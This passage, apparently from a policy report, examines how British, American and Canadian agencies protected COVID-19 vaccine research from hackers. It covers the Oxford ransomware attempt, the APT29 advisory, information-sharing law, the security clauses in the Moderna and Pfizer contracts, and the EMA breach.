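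The NCSC has also withdrawn from some of the simpler work. Its policy, set out in *Introducing Active Cyber Defence 2.0*, is to provide only what the market cannot and to hand over most successful new services within three years. It therefore decided to retire Web Check and Mail Check by 31 March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Set to Retire Web Check and Mail Check Tools* (2025). Organisations can buy similar checks from private firms, though these firms cannot offer GCHQ's intelligence.

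### The ransomware attempt on Oxford

Universities are hard to defend. Oxford has dozens of colleges and departments, many with their own IT staff, and nearly 70,000 user accounts. An intruder who gets into one account can use it to look for a way into others. *Keeping Oxford secure* (Ingram, 2023) reports that the university suffered four times as many cyberattacks in early 2020 as in 2019. Graham Ingram was the university's chief information security officer and led its response to attacks during the vaccine's development.

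He feared most for the clinical trial data. If Oxford had lost the data or could no longer trust it, researchers would have had to run the trials again. Ransomware can cause both problems. Good backups can replace the locked files, but an intruder has still been inside the system, so the researchers would have to satisfy themselves and the regulator that nobody had altered any records.

The NCSC began working with universities on their resilience about five months before the attack. Oxford also took emergency measures. The most important was multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, in addition to a password, so a hacker who has tricked a researcher into revealing a password still cannot log in. Oxford introduced it first on the systems that supported research into the vaccine and COVID-19 treatments.

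The attempted ransomware attack came in autumn 2020, when the vaccine was in the last stage of its trials. To deal with attacks that year, Ingram's team worked with the IT staff of the Medical Sciences Division, which includes the vaccine researchers, and with other departments, Jisc and many people from the NCSC.

In November 2021 the NCSC announced that Oxford had protected itself from the attempt "as a result of implementing the NCSC's services", but did not say which services. Ingram, describing 2020 as a whole, wrote that the emergency measures, such as multi-factor authentication, had intercepted some attacks, and that security software the university already had, such as the commercial product Sophos, had caught others. The two accounts could both be true, since the NCSC may have recommended the emergency measures or spotted the attack first. But the NCSC was describing its own success,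 and its statement is not enough to show that Oxford would have failed without the agency's help.

The strongest statements about the danger came in April 2024, when the university invited the NCSC to Oxford to thank it for keeping the vaccine research secure. Patrick Grant, a pro-vice-chancellor at the university, said that "we came close to seeing our research being critically disrupted". Ingram, who had left his post by then, said that the university and the NCSC had together avoided a "calamity" that could have affected millions of lives. Both remarks appear in the university's own account of the event.

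Grant's admission deserves some weight, because universities do not usually volunteer that they nearly lost control of their most important research. But he was speaking at an event held to give thanks, and praise for a rescuer tends to make the danger sound greater. He did not say which incident he meant. It was probably the ransomware attempt, but he may have meant the whole year's attacks.

Neither Oxford nor the NCSC has publicly said who was responsible, exactly when the attack happened or how the attackers tried to get in. It is also unclear whether they reached any computers used for the vaccine, whether they locked any files and who first noticed them. Without these details, it is hard to judge how serious the attack was. If software had blocked a malicious attachment in someone's inbox, the attack would have been routine for a large university. If the attackers had already been moving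 through the medical school's network, Oxford would have had a very narrow escape. Grant's words suggest something closer to the second case.

The NCSC's silence was normal. In November 2020, after press reports that hackers had tried to break into AstraZeneca and Oxford, the agency said it was giving vaccine researchers "ongoing and proactive support" and that it did not routinely give updates on operational matters.

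In February 2021 the press reported that hackers had broken into an Oxford structural biology laboratory that was studying COVID-19. This break-in was separate from the earlier ransomware attempt. The university said that no clinical research took place in the affected area and that it had notified the NCSC, according to ITPro's *Oxford University COVID lab falls victim to hackers*.

Between autumn 2020 and spring 2021, Oxford extended multi-factor authentication to the rest of the university. It recorded 2,091 confirmed security incidents from 1 January to 12 September 2020, before the change, and 199 in the same period of 2023, a fall of about 90%. Ingram credited multi-factor authentication with stopping many attempts from becoming serious. It cannot explain the whole fall, because the university had also bought a better email filter and improved its monitoring, and 2020 was an exceptional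 year. Still, such a large drop suggests Oxford would have been safer if it had protected every account before the pandemic, which would not have required secret intelligence.

### What the incident figures count

The NCSC publishes the number of incidents it handles each year. Its totals for the pandemic cover much more than attacks on vaccine research, though writers often quote them as evidence of such attacks.

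| Period | Incidents handled | Connection with the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2019 to 31 August 2020 | 723 | About 200 related to the coronavirus |
| 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2021 | 777 | About 20% linked to health and vaccines |

The table cannot show whether attacks on vaccine developers rose or fell, because the descriptions in its last column differ between the two years. An attack on a hospital would have counted as related to the coronavirus in the first year if it affected the pandemic response, but as linked to health in the second year regardless.

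Just over a quarter of the first year's incidents were related to the coronavirus, and many of those probably concerned the National Health Service (NHS) rather than vaccine research. The NCSC called protecting healthcare its top priority during the pandemic, and vaccine and medicine research was one of five areas in its pandemic work. The other large figures in its account of 2020 are also for its help to the NHS. With the health department's formal consent, the agency scanned more than a million NHS internet addresses and reported over 160 serious vulnerabilities. It also sent the NHS 51,910 indicators of compromise.

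The totals also count every incident equally. The attempt on Oxford fell in the second period, so it was presumably one of the 777 and counted the same as an attack on a local clinic would.

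## What did allied governments do together, and did publicly naming the hackers help?

Between May and July 2020, Britain, the United States and Canada published warnings about hackers targeting coronavirus research, and US prosecutors charged two men. The most detailed warning gave companies a free way to search their own networks for APT29, a Russian hacking group. APT29 then changed its tools and kept spying. Publicity seems to have helped mainly by warning possible victims, and there is little sign that it deterred anyone.

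### Four public measures in eleven weeks

On 5 May, the NCSC and CISA jointly warned that they were investigating large "password spraying" campaigns against health organisations, but they did not blame any country. In password spraying, hackers try one common password on many accounts, then try another. No single account gets enough wrong guesses to lock, and in a large organisation somebody has usually chosen the company's name or the season as a password. In earlier cases, hackers who got into one mailbox had downloaded the organisation's whole address list and sprayed everyone on it. The agencies recommended multi-factor authentication and better passwords, which a small laboratory could adopt without knowing who was attacking it.

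On 13 May the FBI and CISA blamed hackers linked to China for targeting COVID-19 research, along with "non-traditional collectors", a term that usually means people such as students or business partners who gather information for a state without being professional spies. The two agencies published no indicators of compromise, so a company could not use the warning to check whether these hackers had already broken in. Most of the advice was general, such as installing security fixes promptly, but the agencies also said that any organisation the press had linked to COVID-19 research should expect more attacks. Health-ISAC, the health industry's information-sharing centre, sent out the warning the same day in its bulletin *People's Republic of China Targeting COVID-19 Research Organizations* (2020).

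The warning about APT29 followed on 16 July, and on 21 July US prosecutors announced charges against Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi. The two men had hacked hundreds of organisations over more than ten years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged*. Prosecutors alleged they worked sometimes for their own profit and sometimes for Chinese intelligence. Coronavirus research was a late and fairly small part of the case. Michigan Public (2020) reported that the men had allegedly probed the networks of companies working on vaccines, tests and treatments, but that prosecutors did not say whether they had stolen any of that research. Officials believed both men were in China, where American police could not arrest them, so a trial was unlikely.

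The announcement still gave defenders useful details about the hackers' methods. The men mainly got in through publicly known flaws in popular software, such as web server programs. Some of these flaws were so new that many users had probably not installed the fix. The hackers disguised stolen data as image files and sometimes hid their programs in a victim's recycle bin. They also returned to organisations they had already stolen from, in some cases years later, so a company that had cleaned up after a break-in had good reason to keep checking for new ones.

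### What a company could do with the July advisory

The NCSC's *Advisory* (2020) on APT29 was a joint document, but the agencies did not all endorse the same claims. The NCSC and Canada's Communications Security Establishment (CSE) attributed the hacking to Russian intelligence, and the NSA agreed. CISA endorsed only the technical details and the advice. In its own statement that day, CSE (2020) listed CISA among the agencies that supported the attribution, which goes a little further than the advisory. The difference hardly mattered to companies, because the technical advice was equally useful whoever the hackers worked for.

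APT29 used fairly simple methods to break in. The group scanned the internet addresses of specific vaccine organisations, then exploited flaws that were already public. The agencies gave four examples, all from 2018 or 2019, in products such as Citrix and Pulse Secure that many employees used to work from home. The hackers also sent targeted phishing emails to collect passwords. The agencies suspected that APT29 kept stolen passwords for systems that might become interesting later. If so, a biotech firm that switched to coronavirus research in March 2020 might already have had its passwords stolen.

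Once inside, APT29 sometimes installed its own malware. With WellMess, the hackers could run commands on an infected computer and copy files to or from it. Researchers had described WellMess in 2018, but nobody had publicly connected it to APT29. WellMail was a smaller program that ran commands and sent the results to a server address written into its code. The agencies also described SoreFang, which collected information about the victim's computer and downloaded more malware. They cautioned that other hackers had attacked the make of device SoreFang targeted, so an attack on one did not necessarily come from APT29.

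The appendix to the NCSC document, its most practical part, contained 54 internet addresses, 37 file signatures and 16 detection rules. A file signature, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file changes the code completely, so a signature catches only exact copies. A detection rule describes features that several versions of a program share. One of the rules for SoreFang matches the phrase "All usres directory", a spelling mistake in the malware that its developers could overlook while making many small changes to the program.

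A 60-person biotech firm that no agency had ever phoned could still use the advisory. Its IT manager could search the firewall's records for the 54 addresses, run the detection rules on the firm's computers, fix the four listed flaws and turn on multi-factor authentication. This might take someone with experience a day or two. A match would be a strong reason to call for help, and CSE asked Canadian organisations that suspected an attack to contact it. Finding no match would be much weaker evidence that the firm was safe, because a hacker who logs in with a stolen password may not need any malware.

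The advisory reached people outside the agencies' usual contacts. UCLA's *Malicious Activity Targeting COVID-19 Research, Vaccine Development* and a notice from the University of Guelph in Canada passed it on to staff. Analysts at the consultancy PwC used the advisory's WellMail sample to find a related file that the agencies had not listed. The radio station CJME reported that Canadian vaccine makers were following the agencies' advice. It is not known how many organisations found APT29 on their networks using the advisory.

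### Support in Canada and Australia

Like Britain's GCHQ, CSE gathers signals intelligence and contains the national cybersecurity agency, which in Canada is the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Its intelligence analysts spotted foreign hackers targeting the health sector and told the Cyber Centre's defenders, who could then block them. Within a week of the national shutdown in March 2020, the Cyber Centre warned health organisations about ransomware and about states that wanted to steal research. In May it issued advice for organisations doing COVID-19 research.

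In the year to March 2021, the Cyber Centre formed partnerships with more than 100 health organisations, including some that developed or made vaccines, according to CSE's *Communications Security Establishment Annual Report 2020-2021*. It sent them over 20 alerts and helped with more than 85 incidents. These totals cover hospitals and regional health authorities too, and CSE did not say how many of the incidents involved vaccine research.

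The Cyber Centre also held a weekly video call in 2020 where more than 100 people from the health sector could ask about threats, an inexpensive way to help organisations with little security expertise. Scott Jones, the centre's head, told members of parliament in 2021 that it now worked with over 150 health organisations, up from a handful before the pandemic. He said it was offering certain vaccine organisations a protected DNS service, which resembles the one Britain had opened to its vaccine supply chain. The centre had also helped many health organisations find gaps in their security, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #33 for Government Operations and Estimates*.

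Canada's domestic security service, CSIS, contacted more than 225 organisations and briefed at least 2,000 people during 2020, sometimes alongside the Cyber Centre. CSIS's *The Pandemic* explains that it also warned them that a foreign state could get hold of research without hacking, by investing in a company, licensing its patents or recruiting one of its scientists. A firewall would not prevent any of these. Like CISA's figures, the Canadian totals show how much help the government offered but don't measure how much safer the recipients became.

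Australia's agency gave similar help but has published less about it. In February 2021 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2021) said it was working with health organisations, including some that researched, made or distributed COVID-19 vaccines, to improve their defences. It gave no figures in that announcement.

### Did exposure change what the hackers did?

The NSA said the July advisory was meant to expose APT29's activity. Exposure might force hackers to change their tools, help potential victims protect themselves, or persuade a government to stop spying. There is good evidence only for the first of these effects.

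That evidence comes from the agencies themselves. The NCSC and three US agencies said in *Further TTPs associated with SVR cyber actors*, published on 7 May 2021, that APT29 appeared to have reacted to the July advisory by changing its methods. ("TTPs" are tactics, techniques and procedures, and the SVR is Russia's foreign intelligence service, to which Britain and the US had attributed APT29 a few weeks earlier.) The hackers had started using Sliver, a free program that security testers use to simulate attacks. The NCSC thought this was probably to keep their access to organisations they had already infected with WellMess and WellMail.

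The result was mixed for the agencies. They had made two of APT29's tools much less useful, and the hackers had to spend time replacing them. But the replacement was free, and the NCSC's explanation implies that APT29 was still inside some victims' networks after the advisory came out. Those victims were not necessarily vaccine developers, since the group had also used WellMess against other kinds of organisation.

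APT29 also became harder to find. Legitimate security testers use Sliver too, so a company that detects it has not necessarily been hacked. APT29 often used a separate server for each Sliver victim, so an address found at one company did not help other companies detect the group. Indicator sharing in the US and Britain depended on hackers reusing servers and files. The agencies responded by publishing detection rules for Sliver.

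The trade press mostly took the hackers' adaptation as a warning about publishing advisories. Nextgov covered it in *US, UK Agencies Warn Russian Hackers Are Adapting Based on Government Advisories* (2021), and Israel Defense's *Catch 22* described a trap in which Western agencies teach Russian intelligence by publishing. An advisory does show hackers exactly which of their servers and files the defenders know about, so an agency that shares the list privately can expect it to stay useful for longer.

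However, a private warning reaches only the companies that the agency has thought of. In July 2020, CISA was just beginning to identify the hundreds of small suppliers that the vaccines depended on, so a private warning would have missed most of them. Publication therefore looks like the better choice, despite its drawback. Agencies can reduce the harm by phoning known victims first, so that the victims can remove the hackers before the warning is published. If the agencies tried this in 2020, it evidently did not work everywhere. US agencies chose publication again in September 2026 for an advisory on distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another.

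Published lists may also be losing their value. In April 2026 the NCSC warned of "IOC extinction", in which indicators of compromise disappear as quickly as defenders discover them. It gave the warning in advice about hackers who route attacks through large numbers of hijacked home routers and other household devices. A list of 54 addresses would probably protect a company for less time now than in 2020.

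There is less evidence on whether the warnings protected anyone. US prosecutors said the FBI and the victims' own defenders had stopped several attempts by Li and Dong to rob earlier victims again. This suggests that a warned company can keep a hacker out, but those attempts came before the public indictment, so the publicity cannot have been the reason. Officials suggested in July 2020 that APT29's attacks on vaccine research had not been hugely successful, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Officials accuse the Kremlin of cyberattacks on COVID-19 vaccine-related targets*. They said so on the day of the advisory, before anyone could have acted on it.

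The weakest claim is that exposure changes a state's decision to spy. The agencies did not expect it to, since their July advisory predicted that APT29 would probably continue to target vaccine research. Russia also faced few visible consequences that month. Good Morning America's *Russia tried to hack coronavirus vaccine research, US, UK and Canada say* quoted Dominic Raab, the British foreign secretary, calling the hacking "completely unacceptable". A Kremlin spokesman denied any Russian involvement, according to Chemistry World, and the Canadian government would not say whether it had taken any diplomatic action.

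American officials made bigger claims for the indictment. David Bowdich, the FBI's deputy director, said it demonstrated the "serious consequences" that Chinese intelligence and its proxies would face. The charges carried long maximum sentences, but the two men lived in China, so the main consequence was probably that they could no longer safely travel to countries that might send them to the US. That might worry a freelance hacker who works partly for profit, but it is much less of a problem for a ministry that can hire somebody else.

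APT29 kept spying. In 2021 it was looking for Microsoft Exchange email servers with a newly announced flaw, and Britain and the US had also blamed it for the SolarWinds intrusion. The NCSC described the group's interest in vaccines as "time-bound" and placed it in 2020, so APT29 may have turned to other targets afterwards. But by 2021 several vaccines were in use and scientists had published the main trial results, so there was less left to steal. Outsiders cannot tell whether publicity contributed to any such change.

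The agencies could fairly reply that nobody can count the attacks a government decided not to order. They also had stronger ways to deter hackers than publicity. A 2019 law allows CSE to disrupt foreign hackers online, and the Canadian government authorised it to do so during the year to March 2021. CSE said these operations were partly meant to deter hackers by changing the "cost-benefit calculus" of targeting Canada, but it did not say whether any of them had protected vaccine research.

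## On what legal terms did private companies accept government help?

Companies mostly chose whether to accept the help. CISA had no power to make a vaccine developer sign up for its services, and the NCSC needed permission before it could look inside a British company's or university's systems. But the US government was also a customer, and its contracts with Moderna and Pfizer covered security, with stricter terms for Moderna. It therefore bought some of the protection and offered the rest for free.

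### Permission and eligibility

In March 2020, two months before Operation Warp Speed began, Ware told a Senate hearing in written testimony that CISA did not want to change the "voluntary nature" of its support for industry (*Dangerous Partners*, 2020). The agency could offer a company vulnerability scans, phishing tests and simulated attacks on the systems that run its factories, and the company could refuse any of them.

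Permission matters more for some services than for others. Anyone on the internet can check whether a public web server is running old software. But monitoring a company's traffic or searching its computers can expose private emails and trade secrets, and would normally be a crime without the owner's agreement. CISA promised network monitoring to up to 15 companies, so it needed each company's agreement.

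Companies that signed up registered their internet addresses, so CISA also knew which computers were theirs. This avoided a problem that Ware described. CISA could find vulnerable systems on the public internet that ran critical infrastructure, but could not identify their owners. Internet service providers knew who the owners were, but the law generally barred them from telling the federal government. CISA might therefore have found an out-of-date control system at a vaccine factory without knowing whom to warn. Ware asked Congress for a power to demand the contact details, and Congress granted one in January 2021, after the first vaccines had shipped.

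A company's eligibility for government help depended partly on whether it counted as critical infrastructure. The US government recognises 16 critical-infrastructure sectors, including healthcare, whose failure would seriously harm the country. Josh Corman told The Verge that CISA could provide its services to "designated critical infrastructure" and that companies on the Operation Warp Speed list got priority. Companies with this status could refuse the help. The category fit large drug companies better than, say, a chemical firm that had never thought of itself as part of the health sector. AI is not one of the 16 sectors. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, August 2026) describes a proposal to add it, with CISA as the lead agency.

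### The 2015 law on sharing threat information

A company that has been hacked may have good legal reasons to keep quiet. It and a competitor may worry that sharing details of the attack with each other would break antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between rivals. If the company tells a government agency, a journalist may request the records, a regulator may open a case, and someone who is suing the company may use what it said.

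According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to reduce these risks, after consulting affected companies and other groups. The act has the same initials as CISA, the agency Congress created three years later, and people often confuse the two.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators of a cyber threat with the federal government or each other, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*, by the law firm Hunton, lists further safeguards covering public disclosure, legal privilege and regulators' use of the information. Companies get these protections only if they follow the act's rules, including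 some that protect privacy.

Suppose a vaccine maker had found a malicious file on its network in August 2020. It could have sent the file's signature and the address of the hackers' server to CISA and a rival developer. The act would have protected it from lawsuits over that sharing, but not from lawsuits over the break-in itself, such as one by trial volunteers whose medical records the hackers had copied.

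The act did not remove every legal worry. Ware told senators that a task force of officials and companies had found that "lingering legal concerns" still limited what firms told each other about supply-chain risks. Unlike sharing the address of a malicious server, warning that a supplier is careless or controlled by a foreign state is an accusation, and the supplier might sue. Such warnings could have been valuable in 2020, when several vaccines depended on the same small companies.

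### Consent in Britain

The British health department handled consent for the National Health Service (NHS) in one step by signing a formal "Direction" that allowed the NCSC to check the security of NHS computer systems, according to the NCSC. Besides scanning from outside, the agency looked for signs of hackers on 1.4 million NHS devices, such as laptops and servers.

No minister could have signed a similar document for AstraZeneca, a private company, or for the University of Oxford, which receives public money but runs its own affairs. Each had to agree for itself. So universities joined Mail Check one at a time, and a vaccine supplier had to register its network before it could use Protective DNS. The NCSC could protect the NHS much faster than it could protect the vaccine's developers, even though it used similar tools for both.

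### What the American contracts required

In August 2020 the Army Contracting Command (2020) issued Moderna a contract worth up to $1.525 billion for 100 million doses. The security clause required Moderna to "implement a comprehensive security program" that protected its people, information, data and facilities. Moderna had 45 days to deliver a written Security Plan showing how it would meet the requirements in an attachment. Officials then had ten business days to send comments, which Moderna had to consider before submitting a final version.

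Moderna also had to provide information for background checks on people who needed access to critical information about Operation Warp Speed, and be willing to let the government vet key staff in "exceptionally sensitive positions". If the programme's security status changed, the government could require Moderna to change its security arrangements. Unlike free advice, these were contract terms, so a company that ignored them would have been in breach.

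In July, the Army Contracting Command's *Technical Direction Letter for Medical CRBN Defense Consortium (MCDC)* (2020) set easier terms for Pfizer. The company had to supply a "Facility Security Plan or Pfizer Equivalent" in any format it chose, and officials could review and comment on the plan. The same list of documents gave the government the right to approve one other item, a letter connected with the vaccine's regulation, so the drafters evidently could have required approval of the security plan too.

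| Term | Moderna | Pfizer |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Up to $1.525 billion for 100 million doses | $1.95 billion for 100 million doses |
| Security document | Security Plan within 45 days, meeting the government's listed requirements | "Facility Security Plan or Pfizer Equivalent" |
| Government's role | Detailed review and comments, then a final plan from Moderna | Review and comment |
| Reporting problems | Anything likely to have a significant effect on schedule, cost or performance | "Diligent efforts" to report anything likely to shift the schedule by a week or more |
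| Routine contact | Check-ins every weekday | Weekly production reports |

Pfizer had a strong negotiating position because it and BioNTech were paying for the vaccine's development themselves. NPR's *Pfizer's Coronavirus Vaccine Supply Contract Excludes Many Taxpayer Protections* reports that the company's supply contract left out intellectual property rights that the government usually gets.

The reporting terms in the table are about delay and cost, not hacking. Both companies would have had to tell the government if ransomware had stopped production for two weeks, but a spy could have copied the manufacturing process without affecting the schedule. Moderna also had to report incidents that created a liability for the project without delaying it, such as a breach of the rules for clinical trials, and a lawyer could argue that this covered a serious theft of data. From these terms alone,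 it is unclear whether either company had to report a break-in that did not disrupt anything.

Moderna also had to give the government a plan identifying its critical components and key equipment suppliers, with addresses and contacts. This plan could have helped CISA find the smaller companies it was looking for, but it is not known whether the contracting officials passed it on to CISA.

Some suppliers' contracts also had security terms. In November 2020 the Department of Defense (2020) included a security clause in its contract with Controlant, an Icelandic company that tracks the temperature of shipments. The clause had the same title as part of Moderna's contract and was labelled "standard language" for all employees who worked on critical information about Operation Warp Speed, so the department had probably used it in other contracts too.

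Whatever their security plans contained, companies also had a financial reason to take security seriously. Moderna stood to earn an extra $3 a dose, or $300 million in all, if regulators authorised its vaccine by 31 January 2021. Pfizer could invoice only after regulators had authorised its vaccine, and only for doses it had shipped. A hack that delayed either vaccine by a month could have been very expensive for its maker.

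The government therefore partly bought cooperation, at least from the largest companies. However, Pfizer's list of required documents and deliveries did not include signing up for any CISA service. Every prime had still joined Cyber Hygiene and Overwatch by December 2020, compared with 62% of the wider group of important organisations. Contracts may explain some of the difference, since companies selling the government a billion dollars' worth of vaccine have good reason to cooperate. But the primes also got the most attention from officials and had security staff who could handle the paperwork.

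### How companies reacted

CISA truthfully assured worried suppliers that it was not a regulator. But the Food and Drug Administration, which would decide whether to authorise the vaccines, is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, which also had staff on Operation Warp Speed's security team. A company could reasonably wonder whether something it told CISA would reach the officials judging its vaccine.

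The 2015 law helped with this because it restricted how regulators could use the threat information that companies shared. A developer would still have needed to tell the Food and Drug Administration about some problems, for instance if hackers had altered trial results.

Companies often came to trust CISA gradually. Cerner, the health records company, first signed up only for CISA's security alerts, The Verge reported. The task force later contacted Cerner about CISA's other services, and the company agreed to a review of its defences. Cerner also met regularly with about a dozen of its largest hospital customers. A handful of them already used CISA's services and told Cerner they were valuable. A recommendation like that probably reassures a nervous company more than a promise from the agency.

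CISA may soon find it harder to present itself as purely a service, because under a 2022 law it will require many critical-infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reported in September that the government was expected to move forward with the rules soon, but that important details were still uncertain.

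### What staff without clearances could learn

Security staff without clearances could not attend the classified briefings, but officials could send them declassified details. Overwatch could also lead to a warning that did not reveal the intelligence behind it.

The automated system that decided which indicators Britain's NCSC could release also had a feature called "Connected Communities". It let partners linked to the system pass indicators on to other organisations in their sector, under agreed rules. A hospital or drug company could then receive a warning from an organisation it already knew.

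Staff who received only the declassified version usually could not tell how sure the government was. A company can block an address without an explanation because doing so disrupts almost nothing, but its managers will want to know how good the evidence is before they stop a production line. The background checks in Moderna's contract did not solve this problem, because passing one does not give an employee a clearance.

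### The 2015 law in late 2026

The law that protected companies in 2020 has become much less dependable. Its ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it late that year, but only until 30 January 2026. On 3 February President Trump signed another extension, which ran until 30 September and applied retroactively to the original expiry date, according to the law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*.

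DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that the latest stopgap lasts until 11 December. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew the protections until 2035. Matishak (2026) reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that the House introduced a spending bill on 8 December that would briefly extend the protections again.

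Companies may still share information during a lapse, but the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explained that the protections do not cover anything they share after the expiry date. Information they shared earlier stays protected. The February extension covered the gap retroactively, but a lawyer advising a hacked company in October 2025 could not have counted on that.

The main obstacle to a long renewal has been Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He told Roll Call that he would support one if it also banned the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Democrats will control the Senate in 2027, and Matishak reported that Maggie Hassan was expected to take over the committee. She has co-sponsored a bill to extend the law by ten years without changes, so the prospects for a long renewal look better than they have for some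 time.

So far the damage seems modest. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. He also said that CISA was issuing fewer alerts because of cuts in staff and money.

Daniel wants Congress to update the law's definitions to cover AI, including distillation. Distillation may require only ordinary user accounts and no break-in, so evidence of it is less clearly a cyber threat indicator. Daniel thinks a company could make a good argument that the existing wording covers much of what AI requires, but its lawyers would probably prefer not to rely on that argument.

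### The councils where companies and agencies met

From 2006, companies could discuss weaknesses in their industry's defences with officials through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). The government had exempted the council's meetings from federal transparency rules, so members could meet officials privately.

The Department of Homeland Security abolished CIPAC in March 2025. Industry representatives said their sectors then stopped discussing some sensitive issues with the government, according to Smart Cities Dive. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reports that companies also lost access to intelligence and support they had come to expect.

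At the end of June 2026, the department announced a replacement called the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. CISA manages it and appoints its members. It can have councils for individual sectors, problems that affect several sectors, industries that span sectors, and regions. Its meetings are exempt from the federal law that requires advisory committees to meet openly, so companies can again speak to officials in private.

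But Smart Cities Dive reported that ANCHOR-CI does not include CIPAC's liability protections. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said industry leaders had relied on those protections to talk candidly about sensitive vulnerabilities. He wants the government to deal with the legal risks that often stop companies from sharing information about incidents.

The gap would matter to a company in the position of a 2020 vaccine maker. While the 2015 law is in force, the company's security chief has legal protection when giving CISA the address of a hostile server. If the same person tells an ANCHOR-CI meeting that the company has ignored a serious weakness for two years, the public will not learn of it from the minutes, but a regulator at the meeting might hear it. ANCHOR-CI's first term lasts only two years, although the department can renew it any number of times.

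## Did the protection work?

Success would mean that hackers did not delay a vaccine, falsify the data behind one or steal the research. Officials know of no vaccine that a cyberattack delayed, and there is no public sign that anyone altered trial data, but hackers did steal vaccine documents. It is much harder to say how much of the good outcome was due to the protection.

Outsiders could also see some of these harms more easily than others. A long delay to a vaccine would have been almost impossible to hide in 2020. False trial results might have come to light once millions of people had the vaccine and doctors could see whether it worked. But a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so its owner may never find out. A lack of public reports of harm is therefore good evidence against a long delay, weaker evidence against tampering and hardly any evidence against theft.

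### Delay

The Verge reported that no cyberattack had delayed the development or distribution of the vaccines by July 2021. Steve Luczynski, who led CISA's COVID task force, said his team could not take all the credit, because it was hard to know whether its work was the reason, but he was "confident we contributed to making things better."

Luczynski was judging his own team, but there is other evidence that hackers caused no long delay. GAO's *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022) reports that regulators authorised the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in December 2020 and that the government began distributing doses immediately. If hackers had delayed either company by a month, too many people would have known for it to stay secret easily. But a laboratory that took its computers offline for three days to look for an intruder would probably not have announced it.

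Criminals seem to have come closer than spies to causing a serious delay. The NZ Herald reported that the September 2020 ransomware attack on eResearchTechnology, a clinical-trial software company, slowed some trials over two weeks. HIPAA Journal reported that it was unclear whether, or how much, the attack had affected AstraZeneca's vaccine trial. The attack also hit Bristol Myers Squibb, which was leading work on a rapid coronavirus test.

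In a worse case, one of India's largest makers of generic drugs reportedly had to shut plants in several countries after a cyberattack (World Economic Forum, 2020). Days earlier, it had received permission to start final-stage trials of a coronavirus vaccine. The company was not one of Operation Warp Speed's vaccine developers, so the attack is not evidence that the American protection failed. But it shows that attackers could stop production at a company working on a vaccine.

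### Tampering and the European Medicines Agency breach

The closest thing to tampering happened at the European Medicines Agency, the European Union's drug regulator. The agency held confidential documents from several vaccine developers so that it could evaluate their products. In December 2020 it disclosed that hackers had broken in.

The intruders got into a single IT application and mainly looked for data on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Cyberattack on EMA*. Mezher's *Cyberattack* (2021) reported that Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna had acknowledged that the hackers accessed their documents. BioNTech said that no one had breached its systems or Pfizer's, according to BioPharm International's *EMA Launches Investigation into Cyberattack* (2020). CISA's ability to scan Pfizer's network did not protect documents the companies had already sent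 to the EMA in Amsterdam.

In January 2021 some of the stolen documents appeared online, including internal emails from November about the vaccines' evaluation. The European Medicines Agency first said that the hackers had "manipulated" some of the correspondence. It later clarified that the individual emails were authentic, but that the hackers had combined messages from different people, taken screenshots from several mailboxes and added their own titles, "in a way which could undermine trust in vaccines".

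The hackers changed how the evidence looked to the public, as American defense officials had feared, but there is no sign that they changed the evidence itself. The damage seems to have been small. The agency said its timetable for approvals did not change, and the EU authorised two vaccines around the New Year. In a heading of its note *Hack & Leak EMA ondermijnt vertrouwen Nederlanders in vaccins vooralsnog niet*, the Dutch Ministry of Health said the leak had not so far undermined Dutch people's trust in vaccines, though this covers only one country.

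The Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant blamed both Russian and Chinese spies, citing people close to the investigation, according to Reuters (2021). The Chinese hackers reportedly got in through a German university in the first half of 2020. The Russians came later and had access for more than a month after exploiting flaws in the agency's two-step login, Gizmodo reported. They mostly wanted to know where Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine was going and how much each customer was buying. Oxford had relied on two-step login as its main emergency measure, so how an organisation sets it up evidently matters a great deal.

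Someone could have altered trial data without anyone noticing. A change large enough to make a useless vaccine look good would have become obvious once the vaccine was in use, and the vaccines clearly worked. But a change that hid an uncommon side effect, or made a good vaccine look slightly worse, would have been much harder to spot. In the EU, an official laboratory independently checks every batch of vaccine, which can catch a badly made product but not a false trial result.

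### Theft

The breach in Amsterdam means that the aim of preventing theft failed, at least if that aim covered every copy of a vaccine document. The public does not know whether anyone stole the know-how behind a vaccine from a company that the American or British agencies were protecting.

The most detailed allegation concerns a research university in southern Texas. According to the US Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, a Chinese hacker called Xu Zewei told an intelligence officer on 19 February 2020 that he had broken into the university's network. Three days later the officer told him to target the mailboxes of particular virologists and immunologists working on COVID-19, and Xu later confirmed that he had the contents. Xu denies the prosecutors' claims, according to Nextgov's *Italy extradites alleged Chinese state-backed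 hacker to US* (2026).

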